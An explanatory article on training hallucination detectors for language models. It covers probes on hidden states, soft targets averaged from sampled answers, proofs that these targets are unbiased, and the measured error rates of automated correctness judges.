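# Building unbiased training targets for hallucination detection with imperfect correctness judges

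## Hallucination detectors, correctness judges and the question of bias

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can answer a factual question fluently but incorrectly, which researchers call hallucination. Some studies also apply the word to true statements that a supplied source does not support, but here it means a factually incorrect answer unless a study defines it otherwise. A hallucination detector is a separate, usually much smaller program that estimates how likely the language model is to be wrong. Building one requires a large number of answers labeled right or wrong. People cannot label that many, so an automated judge does it, but the judge makes mistakes that can carry over into the detector. How much these mistakes distort the detector, and whether the distortion can be corrected, depends on what kind of mistakes they are.

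### Detectors and probes

It is hard to tell from the text of an answer whether it is correct. In *On Early Detection of Hallucinations in Factual Question Answering*, Snyder, Moisescu and Zafar (2023) prompted Falcon-7B, an openly available model, with "The capital of Germany is" and got Berlin. Given "Tsar Peter I was born in", it continued with the year 1984 and a degree from a Croatian university. The second completion reads as smoothly as the first, and only someone who already knows about Peter the Great will notice the error.

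Detectors therefore rely on other evidence. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang et al., 2026) sorts them by how much access to the model they need. Black-box detectors use only text, for example by sampling several answers to the same question and checking whether they agree. Gray-box detectors use the probabilities the model assigned to its own words. White-box detectors use the model's internal activations, and most of the detectors relevant here are white-box.

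A language model splits text into tokens, each a word or part of a word, and passes every token through a stack of layers. Each layer turns the token into a list of numbers called its hidden state. LLaMA-2-7B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers, and each list holds 4,096 numbers. A probe is a small classifier that takes these lists as input. The simplest version, logistic regression, multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the products and converts the sum to a value between 0 and 1, which is the predicted probability of an error. Training adjusts the weights until the predictions are close to the targets that the developer supplies. The probe has no other source of information about which answers are correct, so it learns whatever regularity connects hidden states with targets, even when the targets contain errors.

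What a probe can predict depends on when it runs. Alkiek, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *HARISSA*, attach one probe to the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, which exists before the model has written anything, and another to the hidden state at the last token of the finished answer. After generation there is a definite answer, and it is right or wrong. Before generation there is only a chance. Language models commonly write by drawing each token at random from a probability distribution, so the same question can bring out a correct answer on one run and an incorrect one on the next. (A setting called temperature controls how widely the draws spread; at temperature 1 the model uses its own probabilities unaltered.)

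The quantity to predict at that stage is the true error rate p, the probability that the model answers a given question incorrectly when it samples at a fixed temperature. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) uses the success rate, 1 − p. Because p cannot be observed directly, the paper estimates the success rate by sampling fifty answers per question for its smaller models and only five for a larger one that was expensive to run.

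Researchers usually grade detectors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher risk score than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1. Only the order of the scores matters, so halving all of a calibrated detector's probabilities would leave its AUROC unchanged but ruin its calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. When a calibrated detector assigns answers a 30% risk, about 30% of them turn out to be wrong. Anyone who uses a fixed cut-off needs both good calibration and a good ranking, so Alkiek and colleagues calibrate their probes before applying any threshold.

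### Why machines do the marking

Miftakhova and Zaytsev (2026), in *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing*, train probes on three question-answering datasets with a total of 20,456 training questions. They study five language models and sample ten answers to each question, or about 205,000 answers per model. At a minute per answer, marking one model's answers would take one person about 3,400 hours. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, collected human marks for 900 answers on what they describe as a limited budget. One annotator marked all 900, and a second marked 300 of them as a check. Snyder and colleagues call human annotation the only reliable source of truth, but they label their training data with a string rule, as nearly everyone else does.

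In this literature, a judge is any automated procedure that marks an answer correct or incorrect. The mark, called the verdict, is 1 for incorrect and 0 for correct. Most judges compare the model's answer with a reference answer stored in the dataset.

String matching needs the least computation. Snyder and colleagues convert both texts to lower case and accept the answer if it contains the reference. This works for wordy answers, such as "Berlin, which is also its most populous city" when the reference is "Berlin", but not for paraphrases. Similarity scores are less strict. ROUGE-L, a common one, measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, allowing gaps. Others turn both texts into vectors and measure the angle between them. An entailment model estimates whether one text follows from the other. A language model can also act as judge, with the question,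 the reference and the answer in its prompt. Li and colleagues mark answers this way across 17 datasets, using OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. For some tasks, a program can check the answer by running the model's code against tests or passing a formal proof to a proof checker, as *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) describes.

Developers often combine these methods. Miftakhova and Zaytsev accept an answer if it contains the reference answer, or if its ROUGE-L exceeds 0.6 and an entailment-based similarity score exceeds 0.85.

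None of the comparisons with a reference fully tests whether an answer is true. Valjakka and colleagues separate two criteria that share the label "hallucination": whether the reference supports everything in the answer, and whether the answer is factually correct. A detector of factual errors needs the second criterion, because an answer that adds a true detail missing from a short reference fails the first but is still correct.

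Judges are needed only while the detector is being built. *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (Salehmohamed, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026) runs a substring rule, a similarity score and a language-model judge once, offline, to label whether a given passage supports each answer. The finished probe then works from hidden states alone. It therefore takes little compute to use, but no reference answer is available later to expose a mistake it learned from its judge.

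### One question, ten answers

TriviaQA, a widely used set of trivia questions, supplies lists of accepted aliases because a right answer can take many forms. *CHORD* (2026), which presents another detection method, uses the whole list as the reference for the same reason. One of the questions is "Which American-born Sinclair won the Nobel Prize for Literature in 1930?", and the answer is Sinclair Lewis. In *trivia qa*, the copy on the popular data-sharing site Hugging Face, the list for this question has five entries. Four are versions of Lewis's name. The fifth is "Grace Hegger", whom Lewis names as his first wife in *Sinclair Lewis*, the autobiographical note he wrote for the Nobel Foundation. A judge that uses this list as its reference will accept her name as a correct answer.

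Suppose a language model answers the question ten times at temperature 1, and a judge applies the containment rule to each answer. The answers below are invented, but the list of aliases is real.

| Sampled answer | In fact | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Sinclair Lewis | correct | 0 |
| Sinclair Lewis | correct | 0 |
| Harry Sinclair Lewis | correct | 0 |
| It was Sinclair Lewis, author of Babbitt | correct | 0 |
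| Lewis | correct | 1 |
| Lewis, who wrote Main Street | correct | 1 |
| Upton Sinclair | incorrect | 1 |
| Upton Sinclair | incorrect | 1 |
| Upton Sinclair, for The Jungle | incorrect | 1 |
| Upton Sinclair, who beat Sinclair Lewis to the prize | incorrect | 0 |

Five of the ten verdicts are 1, so the training target for this question is 0.5. Researchers call this a soft target because it can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, whereas a single verdict is either 0 or 1. The developer stores it with the hidden states the model produced while processing the question, and the probe learns to output a value near 0.5 for similar states. A careful person would have marked four of the answers wrong, giving a target of 0.4.

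The judge made three mistakes here, two false rejections and one false acceptance. It twice rejected Lewis because the answer left out his first name, and it once accepted Upton Sinclair because the right name appeared in the same sentence. A different judge would have made different mistakes. Miftakhova and Zaytsev's fallback might have accepted the bare "Lewis", whose ROUGE-L F-score against "Sinclair Lewis" is about 0.67, but not "Lewis, who wrote Main Street", where the extra words lower the score to below 0.3.

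### Bias, variance and two error rates

An estimate is unbiased if it equals the true quantity on average over many repetitions, though any single estimate may be well off. A kitchen scale that reads 50 grams too high is biased, and averaging ten readings leaves the error at 50 grams. A scale whose readings vary around the true weight has variance rather than bias, and averaging ten readings removes most of that variation.

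The target of 0.5 has both variance and bias. Ten new samples from the same model might contain three wrong answers or six, and a developer who can afford more samples can reduce this variance. The judge also tends to reject bare surnames, which biases the target however many samples are drawn. With a thousand samples, the share of 1s would settle at a value that still includes every wrongly rejected "Lewis".

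Two numbers describe how often a judge goes wrong:

- the false rejection rate, a, is the probability that the judge marks a correct answer incorrect;
- the false acceptance rate, b, is the probability that it marks an incorrect answer correct.

In the table, the judge rejected two of six correct answers and accepted one of four incorrect ones. Both kinds of mistake occur with real data. Snyder and colleagues report that their rule rejected an answer about the girdle of Hippolyte, the Amazon queen, because the reference read "Magical Girdle". When asked which British Prime Minister was the 1st Earl of Stockton, the model merely repeated the question, and the rule accepted this because the reference list included "Earl of Stockton".

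The term "false positive" has opposite meanings in neighbouring parts of the literature. Valjakka and colleagues treat a hallucination as the positive outcome, so a false positive is a correct answer marked as a hallucination. Gupta and Joshi survey reinforcement learning, in which a model earns a reward for each answer that a checker accepts. Acceptance is the positive outcome there, so a false positive is a wrong answer that earns the reward.

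| Judge's mistake | Symbol | Valjakka and colleagues | Gupta and Joshi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks a correct answer incorrect | a | false positive | false negative |
| Marks an incorrect answer correct | b | false negative | false positive |

Whether targets are unbiased also depends on which questions one averages over. A judge could be too harsh on questions about people and too lenient on questions about dates, with the errors cancelling in the average over the whole dataset. Each individual target would still be biased, and a probe that can distinguish the two kinds of question from their hidden states would learn both biases.

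### A guarantee with a condition

Miftakhova and Zaytsev prove that the share of incorrect answers among independent samples is an unbiased estimate of the true error probability p, and that no other unbiased estimate based on the same correctness marks has lower variance. The proof assumes the marks are correct. They acknowledge that their automated evaluation occasionally errs and that such errors, "if systematic, can bias the soft-target estimator away from the true error probability", which voids the guarantee. They advise using the method where answers can be checked reliably and taking care elsewhere.

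Even random errors by a judge can bias the targets. The errors need not be systematic in the usual sense of depending on some property of the question or the answer, such as length or wording. If the model always answers a certain question correctly, p is 0, but a judge that rejects one correct answer in twenty at random will produce targets that average 0.05. So the condition is stricter than it first looks, and few judges of free-text answers can be expected to meet it. The remaining question is whether a developer with only a faulty judge can still construct unbiased targets, and what extra information this would take.

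Some systems abstain, search for documents or route a question to a stronger model when the predicted risk crosses a threshold. Training targets that are too high make these systems hold back answers that would have been correct, and targets that are too low make them let wrong answers through. If the judge's errors also correlate with a feature such as answer length, the system will flag the wrong questions, and moving the threshold will not fix that.

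## How soft targets are built and why a perfect judge makes them unbiased

In the Sinclair Lewis example, the developer sampled ten answers, had a judge mark each one and averaged the verdicts. In general, for N answers sampled at temperature 1 with verdicts Z₁ to Z_N, the soft target is ŷ = (Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N) / N. Miftakhova and Zaytsev set N to 10, so their targets are multiples of 0.1. The proofs below assume that the judge is never wrong.

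They chose temperature 1 because the model then draws from the distribution it learned, which leaves no setting to tune. But the same question has a different p at a different temperature, and Miftakhova and Zaytsev did not measure how much this matters. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, using OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b at temperatures 1, 0.5 and 0.25. On TriviaQA, its average accuracy stayed between 65% and 66%, and the ranking of questions by success rate at 0.25 correlated at 0.92 with the ranking at 1. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems that the model nearly always solves, average accuracy also hardly changed, but the rank correlation was only 0.64.

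### What a single greedy label misses

Detectors that run before generation have usually learned from one answer per question. The developer has the model answer greedily, which means taking the most probable token at every step, and labels the question with the verdict on that answer. Greedy decoding gives the same answer on every run, so the label is a fixed 0 or 1, and its error is that number minus p. (Miftakhova and Zaytsev define the greedy answer as the most probable answer overall. Strictly, the two can differ, because greedy decoding is myopic, as *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) puts it: the best next word may lead to a poor continuation.)

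Suppose a model asked for a year gives the right one with probability 0.3 and each of seven wrong ones with probability 0.1. The greedy answer is right, so the label is 0, but p, the probability of a wrong answer, is 0.7. On another question, the model gives one wrong answer with probability 0.3 and the right answer in seven different wordings, each with probability 0.1. The label is now 1, but p is 0.3. The greedy label is 0.7 too low in the first case and 0.7 too high in the second. Repeating the greedy decoding would not help. With more extreme distributions, the error can approach 1.

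Such gaps do not always show up in a benchmark average. *Training-Free Prompt Selection for Efficient Reinforcement Learning With Partial Rollouts* (2026) compares greedy accuracy on maths problems with accuracy over four samples at temperature 0.6. The two averages differ by at most 1.7 points for Qwen2.5-Math, but by 12 to 18 points for DeepSeek-R1-Distill, because greedy decoding makes that model repeat itself endlessly. Even for Qwen, large errors on individual questions could cancel out in the average.

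Yang and colleagues looked at single questions, though they compared the success rate with one sampled answer rather than the greedy one. They drew 100 answers to each TriviaQA question from the open model Olmo-3-7B-Instruct. Success rates covered the whole range from 0 to 1, both among questions where the single answer was wrong and among those where it was right.

The greedy label is appropriate when the finished system will decode greedily, because users will see the greedy answer and the detector should predict whether that answer is wrong. The true error rate p matters for systems that sample.

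### The proof of unbiasedness

Each verdict equals 1 with probability p and 0 with probability 1 − p, so its expected value is 1 × p + 0 × (1 − p) = p. Expectation is linear, meaning that the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values. Therefore

E[ŷ] = (E[Z₁] + E[Z₂] + … + E[Z_N]) / N = Np / N = p.

This holds for any N, including N = 1, so the verdict on one randomly sampled answer is an unbiased target. The answers do not need to be independent, but if they are, the variance is p(1 − p)/N. For the question above with p = 0.7, the possible targets compare as follows, where the typical miss is the root mean square distance from p.

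| Target | Average value | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy label | 0 | 0.70 |
| One sampled answer | 0.7 | 0.46 |
| Ten sampled answers | 0.7 | 0.14 |
| A hundred sampled answers | 0.7 | 0.05 |

On easy questions, the greedy label can be closer to p than the sampled target. At p = 0.05, a greedy label of 0 is off by 0.05, while a ten-sample target is typically off by 0.07. But over many similar questions, the sampled target's errors average out because they go in both directions, while the greedy label's errors all go in the same direction.

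Ten samples still give only a rough estimate of p for any one question. Yang and colleagues choose their sample size using the usual normal approximation, by which estimating p to within 0.1 with 95% confidence takes up to 97 samples. They use 100 for testing. Training can use fewer because a probe learns from many questions.

### Why no other unbiased estimate has lower variance

The first verdict Z₁ and the average of all ten verdicts are both unbiased, so unbiasedness alone does not single out ŷ. Miftakhova and Zaytsev show that ŷ has the lowest variance of any unbiased estimate made from the verdicts.

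Let T be the number of 1s (errors) among the N verdicts. Any particular sequence of verdicts has probability p^T × (1 − p)^(N − T), so all sequences with the same T are equally likely. Once T is known, the order of the verdicts gives no further information about p, which makes T a sufficient statistic. Replacing an unbiased estimate's value on each sequence with its average over all sequences with the same T keeps the estimate unbiased and never raises its variance, because the averaging removes only variation due to order. A fraction T/N of the sequences with T errors begin with an error, so averaging Z₁ this way gives T/N, which is ŷ.

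T/N is the only unbiased estimate of p that is a function of T, because T has a property called completeness. If two functions of T were both unbiased, their difference g(T) would average zero for every p between 0 and 1. That average is a sum of terms g(t) × C(N, t) × p^t × (1 − p)^(N − t), where C(N, t) is the number of ways to place t errors among N answers. Dividing the sum by (1 − p)^N leaves a polynomial in p/(1 − p). This polynomial is zero for every p between 0 and 1, so all its coefficients are zero. Therefore g is zero and the two functions are the same. Averaging any unbiased estimate over outcomes with the same T thus gives T/N, and no unbiased estimate has lower variance than T/N. This is the Lehmann–Scheffé theorem applied to verdicts.

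A biased estimate can still be closer to p on average than an unbiased one. Laplace's rule, (T + 1)/(N + 2), pulls every estimate towards one half. At p = 0.4 with ten samples, its mean squared error is 0.017, against 0.024 for ŷ. But ŷ would often be the better training target, because random noise averages out over thousands of questions while a consistent bias towards one half remains.

### From the target to the training objective

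Miftakhova and Zaytsev train their probes with cross-entropy, a loss that penalises a prediction q against a target y by

L(q, y) = −y log q − (1 − y) log(1 − q).

The loss is linear in the target y, so averaging over all the targets that sampling might have produced replaces ŷ with p, giving E[L(q, ŷ)] = L(q, p). Suppose p is 0.4 and sampling gives 0.3 half the time and 0.5 the other half. For a prediction of 0.4, the two losses are 0.632 and 0.714. Their average is 0.673, which is also the loss against a target of 0.4. Training on noisy targets therefore has the same expected objective as training on the true error rates. That objective is lowest at q = p or, for questions the probe cannot distinguish, at their average p.

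Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, used the same property in a different form. They sampled 30 answers per question at temperature 1. If 20 were correct, they added 20 copies of the question labeled "I know" and 10 labeled "I don't know" to the training set. The total cross-entropy over these copies is 30 times the loss on one soft target of 2/3. A soft target therefore has no advantage over the separate yes-or-no labels it averages, and any advantage comes from sampling more answers.

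Squared error, which Lugoloobi and colleagues use for their success-rate probes, is not linear in the target but has the same optimum. Yang and colleagues prove that the expected squared distance to a sampled verdict equals the squared distance to the true rate plus the variance of the verdict, which the probe cannot influence. In testing, however, this variance inflates the measured error even when the target is an average, so they derive a correction that subtracts ŷ(1 − ŷ)/(N − 1) for each question.

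Miftakhova and Zaytsev also derive a learning bound, a limit on how much worse the trained detector can be than the best one available. Suppose that a developer has m questions with N answers each, and chooses among K candidate detectors whose outputs all stay between ε and 1 − ε. With probability at least 1 − δ, the expected loss of the chosen detector exceeds that of the best candidate by at most

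2G + 2 log((1 − ε)/ε) × √(log(2K/δ) / (2mN)).

G is the error that comes from having only m questions, and it would remain even if the developer knew every p exactly. Raising N from 1 to 10 cuts the second term by about two thirds but does not change G. Asking ten times as many questions once each would cut the second term by the same amount and tend to reduce G too. By this bound, adding new questions therefore helps more than sampling more answers to the same questions, as long as new questions are available. N = 1 here means one sampled answer, so the bound does not cover greedy labels, whose bias would remain however much m increased.

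Repeated sampling looks better in an experiment on a related problem. *Robust Length Prediction* (2026) tested probes that predict how long an answer will be, using a fixed budget of generated answers. Its repeated-sampling predictors matched or beat a single-sample method trained on all 7,473 GSM8K prompts, although at seven answers per prompt the budget covered only about 1,068 of them. This result may not carry over to error rates, because the single-sample method also differed in other ways and answer lengths include extreme values that a 0-or-1 verdict cannot have.

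### Other models trained on success rates

Kadavath and colleagues were already using sampled success rates as pre-generation targets in 2022. Their method with 30 samples takes only the question as input. Miftakhova and Zaytsev describe that work as conditioning on a proposed answer, which is true of another of its methods but not this one. Miftakhova and Zaytsev's newer work adds the minimum-variance proof and a direct comparison with greedy labels.

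Kadavath and colleagues fine-tuned the whole language model, which had up to 52 billion parameters, rather than training a small probe. They marked the answers by string comparison. After training on TriviaQA alone, the largest model was well calibrated on new trivia questions and reached an AUROC of 0.864, but its AUROC was only 0.606 on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a missing word. In a footnote, they credit Owain Evans with the caveat that a high target, meaning a high success rate, need not reflect knowledge. For example, a model that picks numbers at random will be right about three times in four when asked to name a composite integer between 1 and 100.

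Several recent projects compute the same average for other purposes. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) trains probes on it, using squared error, to forecast a model's benchmark results during training. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) computes it from 20 answers per question to measure what the model knows, but does not train on it.

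Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification*, taught models to state their confidence in words. For each GSM8K problem, they sampled ten answers and used the share that exactly matched the stored answer as the training target. For LLaMA-3.2-3B, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy on new GSM8K problems fell from 0.21 to 0.06. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) instead groups questions by how consistently the model answers them and uses the group's accuracy, plus a little noise, as the target for each question. Such a target can be wrong for every question in the group even when it is right on average.

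Lugoloobi and colleagues compare success rates with binary success as probe targets, but their comparison does not show which target trains the better detector. Their probes predicted success rates on competition maths with rank correlations of 0.40 to 0.64, whereas probes for greedy or majority-vote success mostly reached an AUROC above 0.7. They conclude that binary success is easier to predict, but rank correlation and AUROC are on different scales, and the two sets of scores come from different problem sets.

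### What the guarantee assumes

The proofs and the bound together rest on the following assumptions:

- Every answer is either correct or incorrect, with no partial credit.
- The N answers are independent draws from the same model, prompt and temperature.
- The finished system samples at that temperature too. Otherwise the target is unbiased for an error rate that no user will meet.
- p lies strictly between 0 and 1. Only the minimum-variance proof uses this.
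- For the learning bound, the training questions are a random sample of those the detector will face, and the candidate detectors are finite in number, with outputs that stay away from 0 and 1.
- The judge assumption: every verdict is true.

A developer can arrange most of these by design, but has to find a judge that satisfies the last. Consistency is not enough, because if a judge always gives the same verdict on the same answer but is sometimes wrong, the same proof holds for the probability that the judge rejects the model's answer instead of for p.

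### The experiments of Miftakhova and Zaytsev

Miftakhova and Zaytsev tested five instruction-tuned models on three datasets. SQuAD has questions about a short passage, Natural Questions has questions with answers in Wikipedia, and HotpotQA has questions that require combining several facts. Every prompt included a context passage and an instruction to give a short answer. The test sets had 1,057 questions for SQuAD and 1,500 for each of the others.

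Their main detector is an attention probe. A linear probe averages the hidden states of all prompt tokens, but an attention probe learns a weight for each token before averaging, so it can concentrate on the informative ones. They trained one version on greedy labels and another on soft targets, both with cross-entropy. These are the AUROC scores, multiplied by 100, for detection before generation:

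| Model | SQuAD, greedy → soft | Natural Questions, greedy → soft | HotpotQA, greedy → soft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 65.39 → 69.24 | 62.79 → 66.30 | 54.41 → 62.53 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76.95 → 80.15 | 68.98 → 71.18 | 58.10 → 58.79 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 85.19 → 85.66 | 78.97 → 81.52 | 74.84 → 74.84 |
| Llama-2-7B | 73.93 → 77.01 | 72.94 → 74.13 | 60.13 → 65.48 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 73.23 → 78.00 | 70.22 → 71.56 | 63.29 → 63.29 |

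Soft targets did better in 13 of the 15 comparisons and tied in two. On SQuAD the gains range from half a point for Qwen3.5-9B to almost five points for Gemma-4-E2B. The advantage was statistically significant in a test on the rankings across all model and dataset pairs. The two ties on HotpotQA may be copying errors, because probes trained on different targets should rarely agree to a hundredth of a point over 1,500 questions.

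For detection after generation, the gains from soft targets were inconsistent, and on SQuAD two of the five models did slightly worse with them. This fits the theory, because once an answer exists, the detector should predict whether that answer is wrong, and the error rate over ten other answers is only loosely related to whether this one is wrong.

It is unclear how much of the gain comes from unbiasedness, because the greedy label is biased and the two versions also use different numbers of answers per target. A third version trained on one sampled answer per question, which is unbiased but noisy, would have separated the two effects. AUROC measures only ranking, so it cannot show whether the probes' outputs match p.

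Miftakhova and Zaytsev did vary N, on HotpotQA with two models:

| Samples per question | Llama-2-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 57.47 | 52.47 |
| 5 | 58.17 | 53.82 |
| 10 | 59.07 | 58.26 |

More samples helped each time, as the variance formula predicts, but most of the gains are small given that an AUROC from 1,500 questions has a standard error of about 1.5 points. The Llama score for ten samples is below the greedy-label score of 60.13 and more than six points below the 65.48 reported in the main results for what should be the same configuration. The paper does not explain the difference between the two results.

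The paper also tests five other formulas for the target. Two keep the verdicts but also use the probability the model assigned to each answer. The other three drop the verdicts and use semantic dissimilarity, which is 1 minus the similarity between the vectors of the answer and the reference. The scores are averages over models.

| Target | SQuAD | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of answers judged incorrect | 79.45 | 74.13 |
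| The same share, weighted by answer probability | 77.77 | 74.02 |
| Relative probability of incorrect and correct answers | 66.16 | 73.75 |
| Dissimilarity of the greedy answer | 62.03 | 55.93 |
| Average dissimilarity of the samples | 54.68 | 58.24 |
| Average dissimilarity, weighted by answer probability | 59.31 | 58.90 |

Probable answers already appear more often among the samples, so weighting by probability counts their probability twice and introduces a bias. Dissimilarity estimates something other than error, since "1931" is very similar to the correct answer "1930" but is still wrong.

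Soft targets failed on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with ten options per question. For Qwen2.5-7B, the attention probe scored 74.40 with greedy labels and 56.95 with soft targets, well below even the linear probe with greedy labels at 69.23. For Qwen2.5-3B, it scored 53.55 with soft targets and 50.00 with greedy labels, the score of a probe that gives every question the same output, so training had probably collapsed. Miftakhova and Zaytsev conclude that soft targets do not help when the answer is a single token, but they did not try them on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. The proofs do not predict this failure, since unbiasedness does not depend on the answer format. The failure also counts against their advice to use soft targets where answers can be checked reliably, because few answers are easier to check than a multiple-choice letter.

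### The judge behind these results

For the three main datasets, Miftakhova and Zaytsev used their combined rule of containment, ROUGE-L and entailment-based similarity. An answer that contains the reference is marked correct, even if it only mentions the reference in passing. Any other answer must pass both the ROUGE-L and entailment thresholds, so a paraphrase that shares few words with the reference fails no matter how high its entailment score is.

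Suppose a question asks how long a siege lasted, and the reference answer is "six months". The judge would accept the wrong answer "Nearly a year, although the attackers had planned for six months". It would reject the correct answer "Half a year", which shares no word with the reference. A model that usually writes "half a year" would get a target near 1 for a question it always answers correctly.

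Miftakhova and Zaytsev don't report an error rate for their judge. The same judge also labels the test questions, so a probe scores higher when it predicts the judge's mistakes. This may also have favored the error-rate target over the three dissimilarity formulas, which don't use the judge's verdicts.

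## What errors correctness judges make

To measure how often judges like Miftakhova and Zaytsev's err, Valjakka and colleagues drew 300 questions in roughly equal parts from TriviaQA, HotpotQA and TruthfulQA (TruthfulQA's questions invite answers based on popular misconceptions). Three small open models, Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, each answered every question once at temperature 0.7. One annotator marked all 900 answers, searching the web when the reference answer was not enough to decide, and found 499 correct and 401 hallucinated. An answer counted as hallucinated if it contradicted the reference or contained a specific false detail, such as a wrong date in an otherwise right answer. "I am not sure" did not count as hallucinated.

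A second annotator marked 300 of the answers independently and agreed with the first on 271. Two people would agree on many answers even if they marked at random, so Valjakka and colleagues report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

It is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The annotators reached 0.808 overall, with 0.832 on HotpotQA and 0.690 on TruthfulQA.

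### Support by the reference and factual correctness

One question is which city the River Yarra flows through, and the reference answer is "Melbourne". A model answered Melbourne and added that it is the capital of the Australian state of Victoria. Both statements are true, but the judge, a smaller OpenAI model called GPT-5 mini, marked the answer as a hallucination. Its prompt required every claim in the answer to follow from the reference, which doesn't mention Victoria.

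The annotators judged by factual correctness, a less strict criterion under which this answer passes. The two criteria give different verdicts in only one of these four cases:

| Answer | Support by the reference | Factual correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Melbourne | 0 | 0 |
| Melbourne, the capital of Victoria | 1 | 0 |
| Melbourne, the capital of Australia | 1 | 1 |
| Sydney | 1 | 1 |

The second case is common because chat models like to elaborate. To measure its effect, Valjakka and colleagues took 140 answers that both annotators had marked correct and had a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reduce each to its core answer by deleting words only. Human auditors discarded two failed extractions. In the remaining 138, the average length fell from 48 words to 16. Using the same support criterion, GPT-5 mini rejected 73 of the full answers (52.9%) but only 32 of the shortened ones (23.2%). Elaboration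 thus accounts for more than half of these false rejections. The judge rejected 28 of the answers in both forms, so the rest have some other cause.

Changing the prompt also helps. Valjakka and colleagues tested seven language models as judges, first telling them to check whether the reference supports the answer, then whether the answer is factually correct. The largest change was in the verdicts of GPT-5.4, a larger OpenAI model, on Mistral's answers. With the first prompt, it rejected 297 of the 300 answers, including 144 of the 147 correct ones. Its verdicts matched the annotator's 52% of the time, but a judge that rejected everything would have matched 51%, so kappa was only 0.021. With the second prompt, it rejected only 40 correct answers, though it accepted 17 wrong ones, and kappa rose to 0.619.

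These two prompts differ in more than the criterion, because the second also leads the judge through a series of yes-or-no questions. Valjakka and colleagues therefore wrote a short and a structured prompt for each criterion and ran all four with GPT-5 mini:

| Criterion | Kappa, short prompt | Kappa, structured prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Support by the reference | 0.409 | 0.305 |
| Factual correctness | 0.714 | 0.739 |

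The criterion made a large difference with either layout. The short factual prompt has the same form as the short support prompt but defines hallucination differently. Its definition includes the sentence "Information absent from the reference is not a hallucination if it is true." For this judge, most of the improvement came from changing the definition.

### Error rates by judge

Pooling the counts for the three answering models gives each judge's false rejection rate a and false acceptance rate b.

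| Judge | a, support prompt | b, support prompt | a, factual prompt | b, factual prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 76% | 1% | 15% | 12% |
| GPT-5 mini | 51% | 4% | 12% | 16% |
| GPT-5 nano | 34% | 12% | 13% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17% | 11% | 11% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56% | 12% | 19% | 30% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 36% | 15% | 10% | 34% |
| Llama-3-8B | 43% | 27% | 5% | 65% |

With the support prompt, every judge rejected correct answers more often than it accepted wrong ones. The factual prompt lowered false rejections for all seven but raised false acceptances. This trade-off was worthwhile for the larger models, but with this prompt Llama-3-8B accepted about two thirds of the wrong answers. All seven judges had passed a preliminary test of six simple cases, so a handful of clear examples is not enough to validate a judge.

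Some of the errors in the table are probably the annotator's. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 disagreed with the first annotator on 12% of answers under the factual prompt, and the second annotator disagreed with the first on 10% of a smaller set. If the two annotators err independently and equally often, each is wrong about 5% of the time. If Claude's errors are also independent of theirs, its error rate would be about 8%. These figures are rough because judges and people may well misjudge the same answers.

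The judges that do not use a chat model did worse. Valjakka and colleagues tested ROUGE-L, BERTScore (which compares word vectors from the two texts) and an entailment model. They tuned the thresholds for ROUGE-L and BERTScore on part of the human labels and tested them on the rest.

| Judge | a | b | Range of kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L, tuned threshold | 13% | 49% | 0.35 to 0.47 |
| BERTScore, tuned threshold | 29% | 31% | 0.32 to 0.49 |
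| Entailment model, standard threshold | 94% | 1% | 0.03 to 0.05 |

The entailment model fails because it checks whether the reference implies the answer, so the single word "Melbourne" would have to imply a whole sentence about a river.

ROUGE-L gives a long answer a low score when the reference is short, even if the answer is correct. The answer about the Yarra has 19 words and shares one with the reference, so its F-score is 0.10. The tuned thresholds were therefore very low, between 0.03 and 0.07, which means a wrong answer can pass by sharing a few ordinary words with a longer reference. Most of the detector papers that Valjakka and colleagues survey set the ROUGE-L threshold at 0.3 or 0.5, which would reject the Yarra answer. The containment rule that Miftakhova and Zaytsev used would accept it, but Valjakka and colleagues do not include such a rule in their study, so they give no error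 rate for it.

Whether a judge tends to accept wrong answers or reject correct ones therefore depends on its criterion and threshold as well as its type. Gupta and Joshi reach a similar conclusion about checkers for mathematics and code.

### A check on TruthfulQA

Fujikawa and Sato (2026), in *Max-pooling Network Revisited*, report a much lower error rate for GPT-5 mini, which they used to label their detector's training data. They could not feasibly label enough of their models' answers by hand, so they tested the judge on TruthfulQA, which includes answers that people have already labelled correct or incorrect. The judge rejected 83 of 980 correct answers (8.5%) and accepted 4 of 873 incorrect ones (0.5%). The correct answers it rejected were typically hedged or incompletely phrased.

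These figures leave out some difficult cases. Fujikawa and Sato had GPT-5 mini compare 2,000 answers with the references, then recheck the ones it rejected using its own knowledge. They discarded the 147 answers that it rejected at first but judged factual on the second pass, and they do not report how people had classed them. The false rejection rate of a single comparison with the reference therefore lies between 8.5%, if none of the 147 were correct, and 20% (230 of 1,127 correct answers), if all of them were.

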